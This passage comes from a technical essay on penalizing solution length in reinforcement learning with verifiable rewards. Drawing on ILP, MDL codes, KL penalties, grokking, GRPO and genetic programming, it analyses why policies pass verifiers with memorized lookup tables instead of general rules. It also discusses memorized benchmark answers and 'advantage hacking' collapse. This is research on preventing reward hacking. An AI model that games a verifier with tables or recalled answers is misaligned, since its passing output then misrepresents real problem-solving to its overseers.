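Many ILP systems use the score that puts errors first and size second, including Reducer, which Cropper and Cerna built on top of Popper. Size helps these systems mainly by speeding up the search. If a rule requires a number to be both odd and an integer, the second condition is redundant, so the rule can't be part of a shortest hypothesis. Reducer discards such rules, along with more specific rules that contain the same redundancy. This and a related technique cut learning times by as much as 99 percent without reducing accuracy.

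However, the score that puts errors first is a much weaker defence against tables than the MDL cost. Suppose 50 of 100 trains are eastbound, and 47 of them have a red car while no westbound train does. The red-car rule has three literals and makes three errors. If the language allows facts about trains, a learner using the errors-first score will add three of them, giving a hypothesis with six literals and no errors. The MDL cost is 6 with or without those facts. If the directions were random and no short rule fitted, the learner would produce a table of all 50 eastbound trains. That table would score better than any shorter hypothesis with even one error.

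With an all-or-nothing verifier and a small λ, the reward proposed at the start behaves much the same way, because a rule with even one exception gets no reward for its fit. To reproduce the behaviour of Popper's MDL cost, the designer would have to reward each correct label separately and subtract the value of one label for each literal. Adding a memorized fact would then leave the total reward unchanged. A slightly larger penalty per literal would make the fact lower the reward, and a slightly smaller one would make it raise the reward.

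### A more exact code

Popper's MDL cost does worst when there are few examples, so a more exact measure of length might help. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, built one from the minimum message length principle, a close relative of MDL that derives every code length from an explicit probability. Their message has two parts, like Quinlan and Rivest's, but it encodes the cases in the sample as well as their labels, because the receiver doesn't know which cases were sampled.

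Their worked example is about the numbers from 0 to 9. The positive examples are 2 and 5, the negative example is 3, and the hypothesis is that the positives are the prime numbers. The message takes 17.5 bits:

| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| The rule itself | 2.0 |
| How reliable the rule's predictions are | 6.5 |
| How many of the examples the rule covers | 3.6 |
| Which of the four primes are in the sample | 2.0 |
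| Which of those are positive | 3.4 |

The rule takes only 2 bits because a predicate that is true of many things has a short code. This favors general rules, whereas Popper's score adds 1 for every literal, however general. Lower scores are better in Popper, and the prime rule scores 3 (two literals and one false positive), while having no rule scores 2.

The fourth line is the most important change. When a rule covers many possible cases, it takes more bits to specify which of them appeared in the sample. This solves an old problem that Muggleton had noted with Cigol. If all the examples are positive, the shortest hypothesis that fits them is that everything is positive. Popper's cost function favors that hypothesis, but the new code penalizes it heavily because it covers so much.

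Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 random programs for each of 30 tasks, selected the program that ranked highest under each score, and tested the two programs on new examples. With the full training sets, there was no significant difference between the scores, with or without noise in the labels. When they cut the training sets to fixed sizes between 1 and 500 examples, the new score did significantly better at every size. The biggest gain in balanced accuracy, 6.8 percentage points, came with a single example, the only size at which the preference for general predicates contributed significantly.

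The new score also worked better on one-sided data. In a second experiment, using an approximate version of the score and a proper search, it beat Popper's cost function by 9.2 points when all examples were positive and by 25.9 points when all were negative. So at least some of MDL's trouble with small samples comes from Popper's crude measure of length, and a better code can reduce that trouble.

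However, this code would be risky to use against tables. A table covers only the cases in the sample, so the fourth line adds nothing to its code length for the positives. Sharma and colleagues state that the code gives a better score to a program that covers only the examples seen, provided it makes few errors. Their code for rules has terms for predicates and variables but none for constants, so it cannot describe a list of names. Programs in the first experiment also had at most five rules.

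A rough calculation shows that counting the bits needed to name trains can change whether a rule or a table scores better. Suppose there are 1,000 possible trains, a 25-bit rule makes half of them eastbound, and the sample contains 50 from each half. Specifying which trains are in the sample takes 461 bits under the rule, for a total of 486, but only 279 under a table of the 50 eastbound trains in the sample. If naming those trains took no bits, the table would win by 207. Choosing 50 names out of 1,000 takes 282 bits, which raises the table's total to 561 and puts the rule ahead by 75. A designer who used this code for a policy that writes ordinary Prolog would have to add the bits for names.

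## Applying the penalty to the policy instead of its output

An ILP system's hypothesis contains everything the system has learned, so a penalty on its length covers the whole solution. A language model also stores information in its weights, and penalizing the length of its answers doesn't affect what is stored there, because a memorized rule is as short as an inferred one.

A penalty that also counts the reasoning before the answer could favour memorization, because a model may need thousands of reasoning tokens to work out a rule but none to recall one it has memorized. Recent results are mixed on whether models actually use fewer tokens when they recall.

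### Recall with and without reasoning

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, cut off models' reasoning and made them give the final answer immediately. They used published maths problems and new versions with different numbers and wording but the same difficulty. As they removed more of the reasoning, the accuracy gap between questions a model had seen in training and questions it hadn't grew much wider. They tested finished models, so the result doesn't show what a length penalty does during training. But a length penalty favours short responses that still pass, and in this test those were disproportionately answers to memorized questions.

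Other kinds of recall seem to need more words. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) had 22 models predict properties of molecules from 12 datasets. A model that has learned chemistry can get close to a published value, but it shouldn't keep matching the third digit, which is usually within the measurement error. They flagged a pairing of model and dataset if the later digits matched more often than guesses from the dataset's typical values would. They flagged 47 of the 264 pairings at the lowest reasoning setting and 89 at a higher one. One explanation, from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), is that writing down related facts can help a model recall one that the bare question doesn't trigger.

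A memorized response can also include a memorized derivation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a public benchmark. The model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and answered 53.6 percent correctly, often with a coherent chain of reasoning. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent. A length penalty might shorten the recited derivation, but the answer would still come from memory.

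RLVR can bring these memories out even when the reward carries no information. In the same paper, random rewards noticeably raised the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, but only correct rewards gave steady gains on freshly generated arithmetic problems. The paper's explanation is that the training algorithm limits how far one update can move a token's probability, for example to between 80 and 120 percent of its old value. Memorized answers consist largely of high-probability tokens. A token with a probability of 85 percent can never reach its upper limit of 102 percent, so random rewards push its probability up on average.

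### A KL penalty as a code length

Developers already use a penalty that applies to the policy's behaviour as a whole. It grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) over the policy's responses x.

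With logarithms to base 2, the KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to send a response in a code designed for the reference model instead of one designed for the policy. The first code takes −log2 π₀(x) bits, and the second takes −log2 π(x) bits. The KL term therefore penalizes long descriptions in the reference model's code and rewards varied responses.

Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective is

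π*(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They read this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

If the verifier accepts both a rule and a lookup table, they get the same reward. Under the formula, their probabilities then grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the reference model. Here is an example with β = 0.1 and two imaginary puzzles.

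| Puzzle | Rules before training | Tables before training | Rules after | Tables after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 0.1% | 95% | 5% |
| Hard | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 95% |

On the hard puzzle, the policy ends up writing tables almost every time, although the reference model hardly ever did. Similarly, Helff and colleagues found that most tables were answers to the harder puzzles. A stronger KL penalty would lower the share of accepted answers without changing the ratio of rules to tables.

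A KL penalty also does little about answers stored in the weights, because it depends only on the probabilities of responses, not on how the network arrives at them. If the reference model already gives a memorized answer a probability of 85 percent, a policy that always gives that answer incurs a penalty of only 0.23 bits. If the reference model gives the right answer to a new problem a probability of 1 percent, always giving it incurs 6.6 bits. Consistent with this, *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that after reinforcement learning, the model's token probabilities had moved less on MATH-500 than on the new arithmetic problems.

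The penalty somewhat discourages the policy from skipping its reasoning. If the reference model starts with a bare answer only once in a million responses, a policy that always does so adds about 20 bits to its penalty. But the policy can avoid most of this increase by writing the usual sort of reasoning and then giving the recalled answer.

The penalty may matter less in practice than in theory. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance from its starting point. The paper cites a finding that, at a given distance, the penalties raise the measured reward but not the true reward, which is how well the policy does what people wanted.

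### Rewarding predictable behaviour

Before RLVR, researchers had tried charging reinforcement learning agents for information, mostly on simulated robots. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, made an agent pay for the information it took from its observations. In their system, an encoder turns each observation into an internal representation, and a second network tries to predict that representation before the observation arrives. The reward at each step becomes

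reward − λ × log(φ / m)

where φ is the probability the encoder gives the new representation after the observation, and m is the probability the second network gave it beforehand. If the prediction was perfect, the two are equal and the agent loses nothing. Otherwise it pays λ for each bit that it had to take from the observation. The agent can therefore save bits by predicting better, or by staying in situations that are easy to predict.

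In a driving simulation, agents with a small budget of bits overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car ahead. On a walking task with 0.3 bits per observation, agents trained with the method got a return of 3,562, against 1,978 for the best alternative with the same budget. Agents that used fewer bits also coped better with heavier bodies and slippery ground. However, they often got less reward on the task they had trained on, and Eysenbach and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable.

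They also prove a bound on the chance that an agent's return in one training environment differs a lot from its average return. The bound is looser for agents that use more bits. Limiting bits may not prevent memorization, however, because a policy needs very few bits from a prompt to recall an answer stored in its weights. Recognizing one of 1,000 repeated puzzles takes 10 bits, and recognizing one of SLR-Bench's 19,000 takes 14. A policy that works out the rule has to read the trains' properties and labels, which will usually take more bits. On repeated puzzles, a penalty on each bit read from the prompt could therefore favour recall.

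Two years later, *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to actions instead of observations. One agent lost reward for actions that a transformer, trained alongside it, couldn't predict from its previous actions. Another lost reward in proportion to how much each action lengthened the compressed version of its recent action sequence. The compressor was LZ4, which replaces repeated passages in a file with references to earlier copies. Both agents also received the usual bonus for varied actions.

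They tested the agents on eight simulated movement tasks, with five training runs per task. On most tasks, the LZ4 agent learned faster than a standard agent without the sequence penalty. It often finished with a higher return, and at worst matched the standard agent. The transformer agent found simpler movements, in one case holding a joint's control signal constant while walking. It earned about three quarters of the LZ4 agent's return on the hopping, running and walking tasks, but more reward per bit on five of the eight tasks.

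Both groups tested for robustness, not for memorized training cases, so their results provide little evidence about lookup tables. But they show that a compression term in the reward can improve learning when good solutions are repetitive, as in walking. A list of trains is also repetitive, because every line begins with the same fifteen characters, and a compressor like LZ4 would replace most of them with a reference to the line before.

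Saanum and colleagues point out that a sophisticated enough sequence model could learn to predict complicated actions, which would then look simple. They suggest also penalizing the description length of the sequence model's weights.

### Grokking as a contest between two circuits

The standard penalty on weights is weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every training step. This is roughly equivalent to penalizing the sum of their squares. That sum isn't a length in bits, but there is evidence that a lookup table in the weights needs larger weights as it grows.

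Most of that evidence concerns grokking, which Power and colleagues discovered in 2021. A typical task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trains on some of them. It soon gets all the training pairs right but almost all the others wrong. After much more training on the same pairs, it starts getting the others right too.

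*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition between two mechanisms, or circuits, inside the network. One memorizes the training pairs and develops quickly, while the other computes the sum and develops slowly. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. The memorizing circuit becomes less efficient with every example it stores, but the general circuit's efficiency stays the same because it already covers new examples. With enough data, weight decay shifts strength from the memorizing circuit to the general one.

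Their critical dataset size, at which the two circuits are equally efficient, corresponds to the break-even point between a list and a rule. It should not depend on how strong the weight decay is, just as the rule beats the list at any positive λ once there are enough trains.

To test this, Varma and colleagues first measured memorization alone by training networks on random answers. They found that equally confident answers needed larger weights as the dataset grew. In networks that had only the general circuit, the size of the weights didn't depend on the amount of data. They also took a network that had learned to add and continued training it on a small part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, the network's accuracy on other pairs fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was almost the same at every strength of weight decay.

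To find cases where the memorizing and general circuits were about equally efficient, they trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six settled at a middling accuracy, such as 83 percent. Listing 1,500 answers takes about 10,000 bits. If the size of the weights roughly tracks description length, the general circuit is about that long too, which is surprising because a programmer can write the same rule in a few characters. The critical size depends on the language used to describe the rule, and a network's weights are a very different language from Prolog or Python.

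If ungrokking also happens in large policies, a developer could train a policy that finds rules, continue training it on a few hundred repeated puzzles, and end up with one that recalls answers. The experiments used one-layer networks, so this is only a possibility.

Recent work supports a role for weight decay in grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs in which grokking occurred. The amount of data had the steepest effect on how soon grokking happened, and doubling the weight decay cut the time to grokking by about 36 percent. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), however, describes a study in which weak decay left networks memorizing and strong decay prevented them from forming a general solution. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) attributes most of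 the difference in speed between transformers and simpler networks to the optimizer and regularization, not the architecture.

The rest of the training signal can also counteract weight decay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) agrees with the weight-decay account overall, but reports that networks trained using only the sign of each gradient kept memorizing and got none of the test cases right, even with ten times the weight decay of the main experiments.

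A more serious objection is that grokking can happen without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports it on modular arithmetic while the weights were growing, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites a similar result from 2023. A general solution therefore can't require small weights. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias towards efficient circuits. If it does, that bias may not be enough to maintain a general solution. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), networks trained without weight decay for about ten million steps learned to generalize and then lost the ability on the same data.

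### A false rule with up to 64 constants

If training favours short descriptions in the weights, a network should be less likely to learn a rule as the rule gets longer. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using ordinary training on text, not reinforcement learning. Each maths problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions used a false multiplication rule that added a number from a small table to the correct product. The table held 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, so the false rule was partly a lookup table.

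The question was how much probability a trained network gave to the correct solution. A network that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give it 50 percent. The results for networks with 86 million parameters were:

| Constants in the false rule | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share, against the one wrong answer in the text | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
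| Correct share, against every wrong answer the rule could give | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The apparent preference for shorter rules in the first row of results is misleading, because that row compares the correct answer with only one wrong answer. Suppose a network hasn't learned the table and gives half its probability to the correct answer and an eighth to each of four wrong ones. Against any one wrong answer, the correct answer's share is 80 percent, even though the network is as likely to give a wrong answer as the correct one. Once Krestnikov counted every wrong answer, the correct answer's share no longer rose with the number of constants. He withdrew his earlier claim that the preference grows with the false rule's description length.

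This is good evidence against relying on ordinary training to filter out longer rules, but weaker evidence against the MDL principle. Storing 64 constants of 7 bits each takes about 450 bits. Knowing them saves up to 4 bits on each wrong answer, or about 4,000 bits over a thousand problems. A learner that minimized total description length would therefore store the constants and give both answers equal probability, because they are equally common. The results with 4, 16 and 64 constants are close to equal probability. The 55.6 percent with one constant is harder to explain, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for it.

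Wrong answers were at a disadvantage when the errors were random, so that a network had to memorize each one separately. At 86 million parameters, the share of correct answers was 59 percent with random errors and 48.8 percent when a single consistent rule produced the errors. But smaller networks showed no preference for correct answers on the same text, even with random errors.

Krestnikov ran another experiment on networks with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, varying how easily a network could learn which wrong answer would appear. The networks were correct 55 to 57 percent of the time when the wrong answer was chosen at random, and 43 to 45 percent when it depended on one visible digit. He concludes that predictability matters more than length. But he acknowledges that an easily learned choice is also shorter to describe, so the experiment can't fully separate the two.

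The same measurement problem would affect a study of lookup tables in a policy. A policy can write the same table with its entries in any order, and it might give each order a tiny probability. Comparing the probability of the rule with that of a single order would make the policy seem to favour rules, even if it wrote tables half the time.

### Penalizing the change in the weights

A pretrained policy's weights encode far more than solutions to training puzzles, so shrinking all of them would damage other abilities. A developer could instead penalize only the change in the weights since reinforcement learning began. In the message analogy, the receiver already has the starting model, so the sender transmits only the update.

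A strict limit on the update would at least restrict new memorization. If training could change only 10,000 parameters, and each could store 3.6 bits, the update could store about 180 of the 19,000 rules in SLR-Bench, at 200 bits per rule. The 3.6 figure comes from networks that Morris and colleagues trained from scratch, so it may not hold for updates. The limit would be useful only if the policy could learn to find rules within it, perhaps by building on skills from pretraining.

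A penalty on the policy would do much less about answers the starting model already contains. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained using RLVR with uninformative or wrong rewards. As training went on, the model became more confident of the answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the text of the problems. Llama and OLMo models did not show this pattern.

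To find where the answers came from, Yan and colleagues copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and checked whether its accuracy recovered. They traced the trigger for retrieving a memorized answer to layers 18 to 20. The largest changes came in later layers, which they conclude were adapting to the retrieved answer rather than storing new knowledge. The size of the change therefore did not reliably indicate how much the model had memorized. They could also strengthen or weaken the recall by rescaling the inputs to selected neurons. An update as small as this rescaling would incur almost no penalty, because the answers were already in the weights before the training began.

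## Adding a length penalty to a reward: weighting and collapse

A penalty on the written answer is much easier to apply than one on the policy's weights, because the verifier can measure the answer directly. The designer still has to choose the penalty weight λ. This is difficult because the policy has to search for a rule, and on a hard puzzle most attempts fail. If the policy could choose between a finished rule and a finished table, any positive λ would favor the shorter rule.

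### When it pays to attempt the rule

This derivation assumes a simplified choice, and nobody has tested it on a trained policy. Suppose the policy can write a table, which has length T and always passes; attempt the rule, which has length R and passes with probability p; or give an empty answer, which has length zero and always fails. A pass is worth 1.

If the designer charges every answer for its length, the average rewards are:

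- table: 1 − λT
- attempt at the rule: p − λR
- empty answer: 0

The attempt scores higher than the table if λ is above (1 − p)/(T − R), and higher than the empty answer if λ is below p/R. Both conditions can hold only if p is greater than R/T. For 100 trains, with a 25-bit rule and a 96-bit table, p must be greater than about 0.26.

The designer could instead apply the penalty only to answers that pass. A failed attempt then gets 0 whatever its length, so the average reward for attempting the rule is p(1 − λR). This is higher than the table's reward if λ is above (1 − p)/(T − pR), and higher than the empty answer's if λ is below 1/R. Some λ now meets both conditions whenever the rule is shorter than the table and p is above zero.

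| Chance that an attempt passes | Usable λ, charging every answer | Usable λ, charging only passing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0014 to 0.036 | 0.0014 to 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.0070 to 0.020 | 0.0060 to 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.0099 to 0.012 | 0.0079 to 0.04 |
| 10% | none | 0.0096 to 0.04 |
| 1% | none | 0.0103 to 0.04 |

In the row for 10 percent, if the designer penalizes the length of every answer, the lookup table is the best choice until λ reaches 0.0104, where its reward falls to zero. Above that, the empty answer is best. Attempting the rule is never best, because it beats the lookup table only when both rewards are negative. If the designer penalizes only passing answers and sets λ to 0.02, the attempt is best, with an average reward of 0.05, compared with 0 for the empty answer and −0.92 for the lookup table.

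Language models write most of their tables on hard puzzles, where p is low. So a penalty on every answer would fail where it is most needed, and a larger λ would only replace tables with empty answers.

Researchers who use length penalties to shorten models' reasoning have also settled on applying them only to correct answers, for related reasons. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, worried that a wrong but finished answer would otherwise get a lower reward than one that hit the length limit, which would teach the policy not to finish. Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCompress*, wanted to keep the policy from prioritizing length over accuracy.

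### One weight for puzzles of different sizes

A training set contains puzzles of many sizes, and a single λ may not suit them all. By the rough estimates for SLR-Bench, a level 10 puzzle might have a 12-bit rule and a 22-bit list of names. If attempts pass 30 percent of the time and the penalty applies only to passing answers, the usable range of λ is 0.038 to 0.083. At level 20, with a 27-bit rule, an 80-bit list and a pass rate of 3 percent, the range is 0.012 to 0.037, which doesn't overlap with the range for level 10.

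But the designer knows the labels, so she can calculate the table's length for each puzzle and set λ to 1/T. A passing answer of length L then gets

1 − L/T

which is the fraction of the table's length that the answer saves. The table gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. Attempting the rule gets p(1 − R/T) on average, which is positive for any p above zero as long as the rule is shorter than the table. Progol's measure of compression also gives a table zero.

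This doesn't help on puzzles below the break-even point. At level 1, the rule takes 4 bits and the table takes 1 bit, so a correct rule would get −3. The designer would have to drop the length term for such puzzles or leave them out.

An incentive to attempt the rule also isn't much use if the policy almost never succeeds. With a pass rate of 1 percent, the chance that at least one of eight attempts passes is only about 8 percent. The other 92 percent of the time, the policy gets no information about what a good rule looks like.

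A more cautious option is to rank answers by correctness and use length only to break ties, as many ILP systems do. In a reward, this means setting λ so low that no difference in length can outweigh a pass. The empty answer is then never the better choice, but the optimizer also has little reason to risk an attempt at the rule. With λ at 0.0001 and the same 100 trains, an attempt beats the table only if it passes more than 99 percent of the time.

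The ranking suits ILP because a search can keep the best hypothesis it has found and discard its failures. When a policy is trained on average reward, failures lower that average, which favors a lookup table because it never fails on the training examples.

### What happens when the algorithm compares answers in groups

The derivation assumes that training follows the average reward. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rescales the rewards first. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, often eight, and gives each one an advantage:

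advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If every response in the group passes and there is no length term, the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero. With a length term, the only differences come from length. Chang and colleagues show that λ then nearly disappears from the formula, because it multiplies both the differences in the numerator and the standard deviation in the denominator. (A small constant that prevents division by zero keeps the cancellation from being exact.) What remains is

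advantage ≈ −(length − mean length) / standard deviation of length

Suppose a group has seven 96-bit tables and one 25-bit rule, and all eight pass. The rule gets an advantage of 2.65 and each table gets −0.38, whether λ is 0.01 or 0.0001. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula by which a single correct answer among seven wrong ones also gets 2.65, so a length penalty meant to be a tiny tie-breaker has become as strong as the reward for being right.

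The rescaling helps the rule when it passes, but a failed rule attempt among seven passing tables gets an advantage of about −2.65. With a tiny λ and one rule attempt per group, the attempt's average advantage is positive only if p is above one half. That threshold is much lower than the 99 percent needed without the rescaling, but still too high to reach on hard puzzles.

The 1 − L/T reward does better here. When the attempt fails, all eight responses get 0 and there is no update. When it passes, its advantage is 2.65, so its average advantage is positive for any p above zero. The designer must make sure that tables get exactly 0, because GRPO would magnify even a tiny difference. If tables got −0.01, a failed attempt in a group of tables would have an advantage of 2.65, and training would reinforce failed attempts. One solution is to set T slightly below the table's true length and round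 negative rewards up to zero.

Magnified differences are a known problem with GRPO. In experiments reported in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were noisy and made little difference when they were sparse and exact. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the main difference between those algorithms to how each treats this standard deviation.

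A length penalty can also give correct answers a negative advantage. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers a group in which 15 of 16 responses are correct. Before length penalties, the group's mean reward is only a sixteenth below that of a correct answer, so a correct response gets a negative advantage if its length penalty is more than about 0.06 above the group's average.

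Chang and colleagues switched to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips any group whose responses are all correct or all wrong. Every remaining group contains a difference in correctness, so λ still controls how much length counts relative to correctness. DAPO would be a mistake for lookup tables, though. In the group with seven tables and one rule, every response passes the extensional check, so DAPO would skip the comparison that favours the rule.

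### Shorter reasoning is not a shorter hypothesis

Most measurements of length penalties in RLVR concern the length of the reasoning a model writes before its answer, rather than the length of a hypothesis. Penalizing longer reasoning can lower p, the chance of finding the rule. The results still show how optimizers respond to a length penalty.

Chang and colleagues penalized only the text a model writes after its answer first appears in its reasoning. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 53 percent fewer tokens, and its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from about 45 to 52 percent. Part of the gain probably came from more responses finishing within the 8,192-token limit. Across four benchmarks, an average of 23 percent of the original model's unfinished responses already contained the right answer, so shorter responses could raise accuracy without better reasoning.

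Penalties on the whole response tend to reduce accuracy. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 with two kinds of penalty. Larger weights shortened responses faster but also reduced accuracy faster, and they gave lower accuracy even at the same response length. Here are some of their results for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The average covers seven maths benchmarks, including AIME 2024, a hard competition, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

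| Training | Average tokens | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length term | 5,689 | 69.5% | 61.9% | 96.1% |
| Penalty with fixed length limits | 4,712 | 66.3% | 54.8% | 94.5% |
| Penalty relative to the group | 2,993 | 60.3% | 43.8% | 93.3% |
| Extra weight on the shortest correct response | 4,716 | 71.3% | 67.0% | 95.1% |

The group-relative length penalty lowered the score by 18 points on the competition and by less than 3 on the word problems. This fits the derivation, in which a length penalty does the most harm where success is least likely.

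The last row is Wang and colleagues' own method, which has no length term in the reward. Instead, it gives extra reinforcement to the shortest correct response in each group. Its responses were as long as those with fixed limits, but accuracy was 5 points higher. On train puzzles, the same method would favour a rule over longer tables whenever at least one attempt was a rule that passed. Otherwise, it would favour the shortest table that passed.

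Liang and colleagues go further and reward longer correct responses on problems that the model finds hard. They had found that short responses were more often correct, but a batch of 32 long ones was usually more likely to contain at least one correct answer than a batch of 32 short ones. Their seven-billion-parameter model scored 19.6 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 13.1 percent for a similar model without the length reward. Applying this idea to the length of the hypothesis would backfire, because it would reward the policy for writing long tables on the hardest puzzles.

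### Collapse

With enough length pressure, a policy may stop reasoning altogether. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by penalizing length only on problems where all eight sampled responses were correct. Even then, they penalized only responses longer than the group's median.

Responses were 18.8 percent shorter after 170 training steps and 37.5 percent shorter after 385, while accuracy had fallen by 0.3 points and then 2.7 points. When Li and colleagues trained for longer in a separate set of experiments, accuracy always collapsed eventually, and it collapsed sooner when the model had already mastered more of the training problems. The collapsed models gave wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning.

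Li and colleagues explain this as "advantage hacking", in which the model learns that failing with a short response gets a better reward than succeeding with a long one. Their reward formula doesn't quite support that, because the length penalty is never more than 1, so even the longest correct response gets at least the 0 that a wrong one gets. The explanation fits the advantages better. When all eight responses are correct, the longer ones get negative advantages, so training keeps making responses shorter. Once all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so training no longer pushes the model back toward correct responses.

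This is a serious concern for the derivation above, which treats p as fixed. Applying the length penalty only to passing answers makes attempting a rule the best choice, but training may not preserve the skills needed for the attempt to succeed.

The effect also spreads between tasks. When Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to maths problems, the model's responses to programming problems became about 32 percent shorter too. If a penalty on the length of Prolog answers also shortened the reasoning before them, p could fall even though the designer never penalized the reasoning, but nobody seems to have tested this.

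Removing the length penalty early helps. Li and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a length penalty for 15 steps, which made its responses 21 percent shorter and lowered accuracy by less than a point. They then removed the penalty and trained for 145 more steps. Accuracy recovered, and responses were still 10 percent shorter than at the start.

Fatemi and colleagues found that responses can also collapse without a length penalty. They used GRPO to train a small model on four maths problems that it could never solve. Every response failed, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty for moving away from the original model influenced training. The shortest responses quickly fell below 80 tokens, probably because a shorter response accumulates a smaller KL penalty. The 1 − L/T reward could cause the same collapse on a puzzle where the policy never finds the rule, because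 tables and failures all get 0, which again leaves only the KL penalty.

Models can also learn to reason too briefly through imitation. In *ConMax*, Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to shorten worked solutions, then trained other models on the results. Those models wrote over 80 percent fewer tokens than models trained on the full solutions, but their accuracy was 8 to 17.5 points lower. Because they learned by imitation, reinforcement learning can't be the whole reason that short reasoning lowers accuracy.

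### Size penalties in genetic programming

Genetic programming researchers have penalized the size of the solution itself for much longer. Their method keeps a population of programs, selects those that score well, and makes new ones by recombining and altering them. The programs tend to grow even after their scores have stopped improving, which researchers call bloat. The usual remedy is parsimony pressure, a preference for smaller programs. *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming* (Luke and Panait, 2006) compares competing versions of it.

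*On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) argues that parsimony pressure helps by steering the search towards a smaller set of possible programs, a justification much like the Occam bound.

In practice, the length penalty often made results worse. In *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, Soule and Foster (1998) found that the poor averages came from some populations that failed, while others did well under the penalty. An average over many runs can hide this risk. Because RLVR runs are expensive, designers often try a length penalty in only one run, and may see only the success or only the failure.

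Soule and Foster also found a partial warning sign in the relationship between size and performance within a population. Wang and colleagues independently track almost the same relationship in groups of responses. Early in their training, shorter responses were more likely to be correct, but this advantage faded as the penalty continued. For train puzzles, the equivalent would be to check whether shorter passing answers do better on new trains, and to reduce λ when they no longer do.

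Ranking programs by correctness first and size second seems safer. In *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues (2006) evolved programs to classify cases in six data sets, with 100 runs for each method. In one version, when two programs made the same number of errors, the smaller one won. On two of the data sets, this made the programs smaller, but they didn't predict noticeably better. On breast cancer data, the average size of the final program fell from 83 to 22 elements, while its error rate on new cases went from 3.4 to 3.5 percent. On credit data, the size fell from 175 to 142 and the error rate from 29.3 to 29.1 percent.

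This is a fairly close precedent for a compression penalty, because the programs could contain copies of training cases, which gave them a way to memorize. But Gagné and colleagues didn't count how many programs used those copies as a lookup table. Another difference is that evolution keeps a good program once it has found one, whereas a policy has to learn to produce good rules for many different puzzles.

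No published reinforcement learning run yet seems to have penalized solution size on rule-finding or coding tasks and counted the resulting tables. The obvious experiment would repeat Helff and colleagues' training on the extensional check with three versions of the length term: a penalty on every answer, a penalty on passing answers only, and the 1 − L/T reward. The derivation predicts that the first version will produce empty answers on hard puzzles if λ is large, and tables if it is small. It predicts that the other two will produce more attempts at rules, provided the policy sometimes succeeds. Regular counts of tables, empty answers and rules that hold for new trains would show whether those attempts survive long training.

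## How a policy can make a table look short

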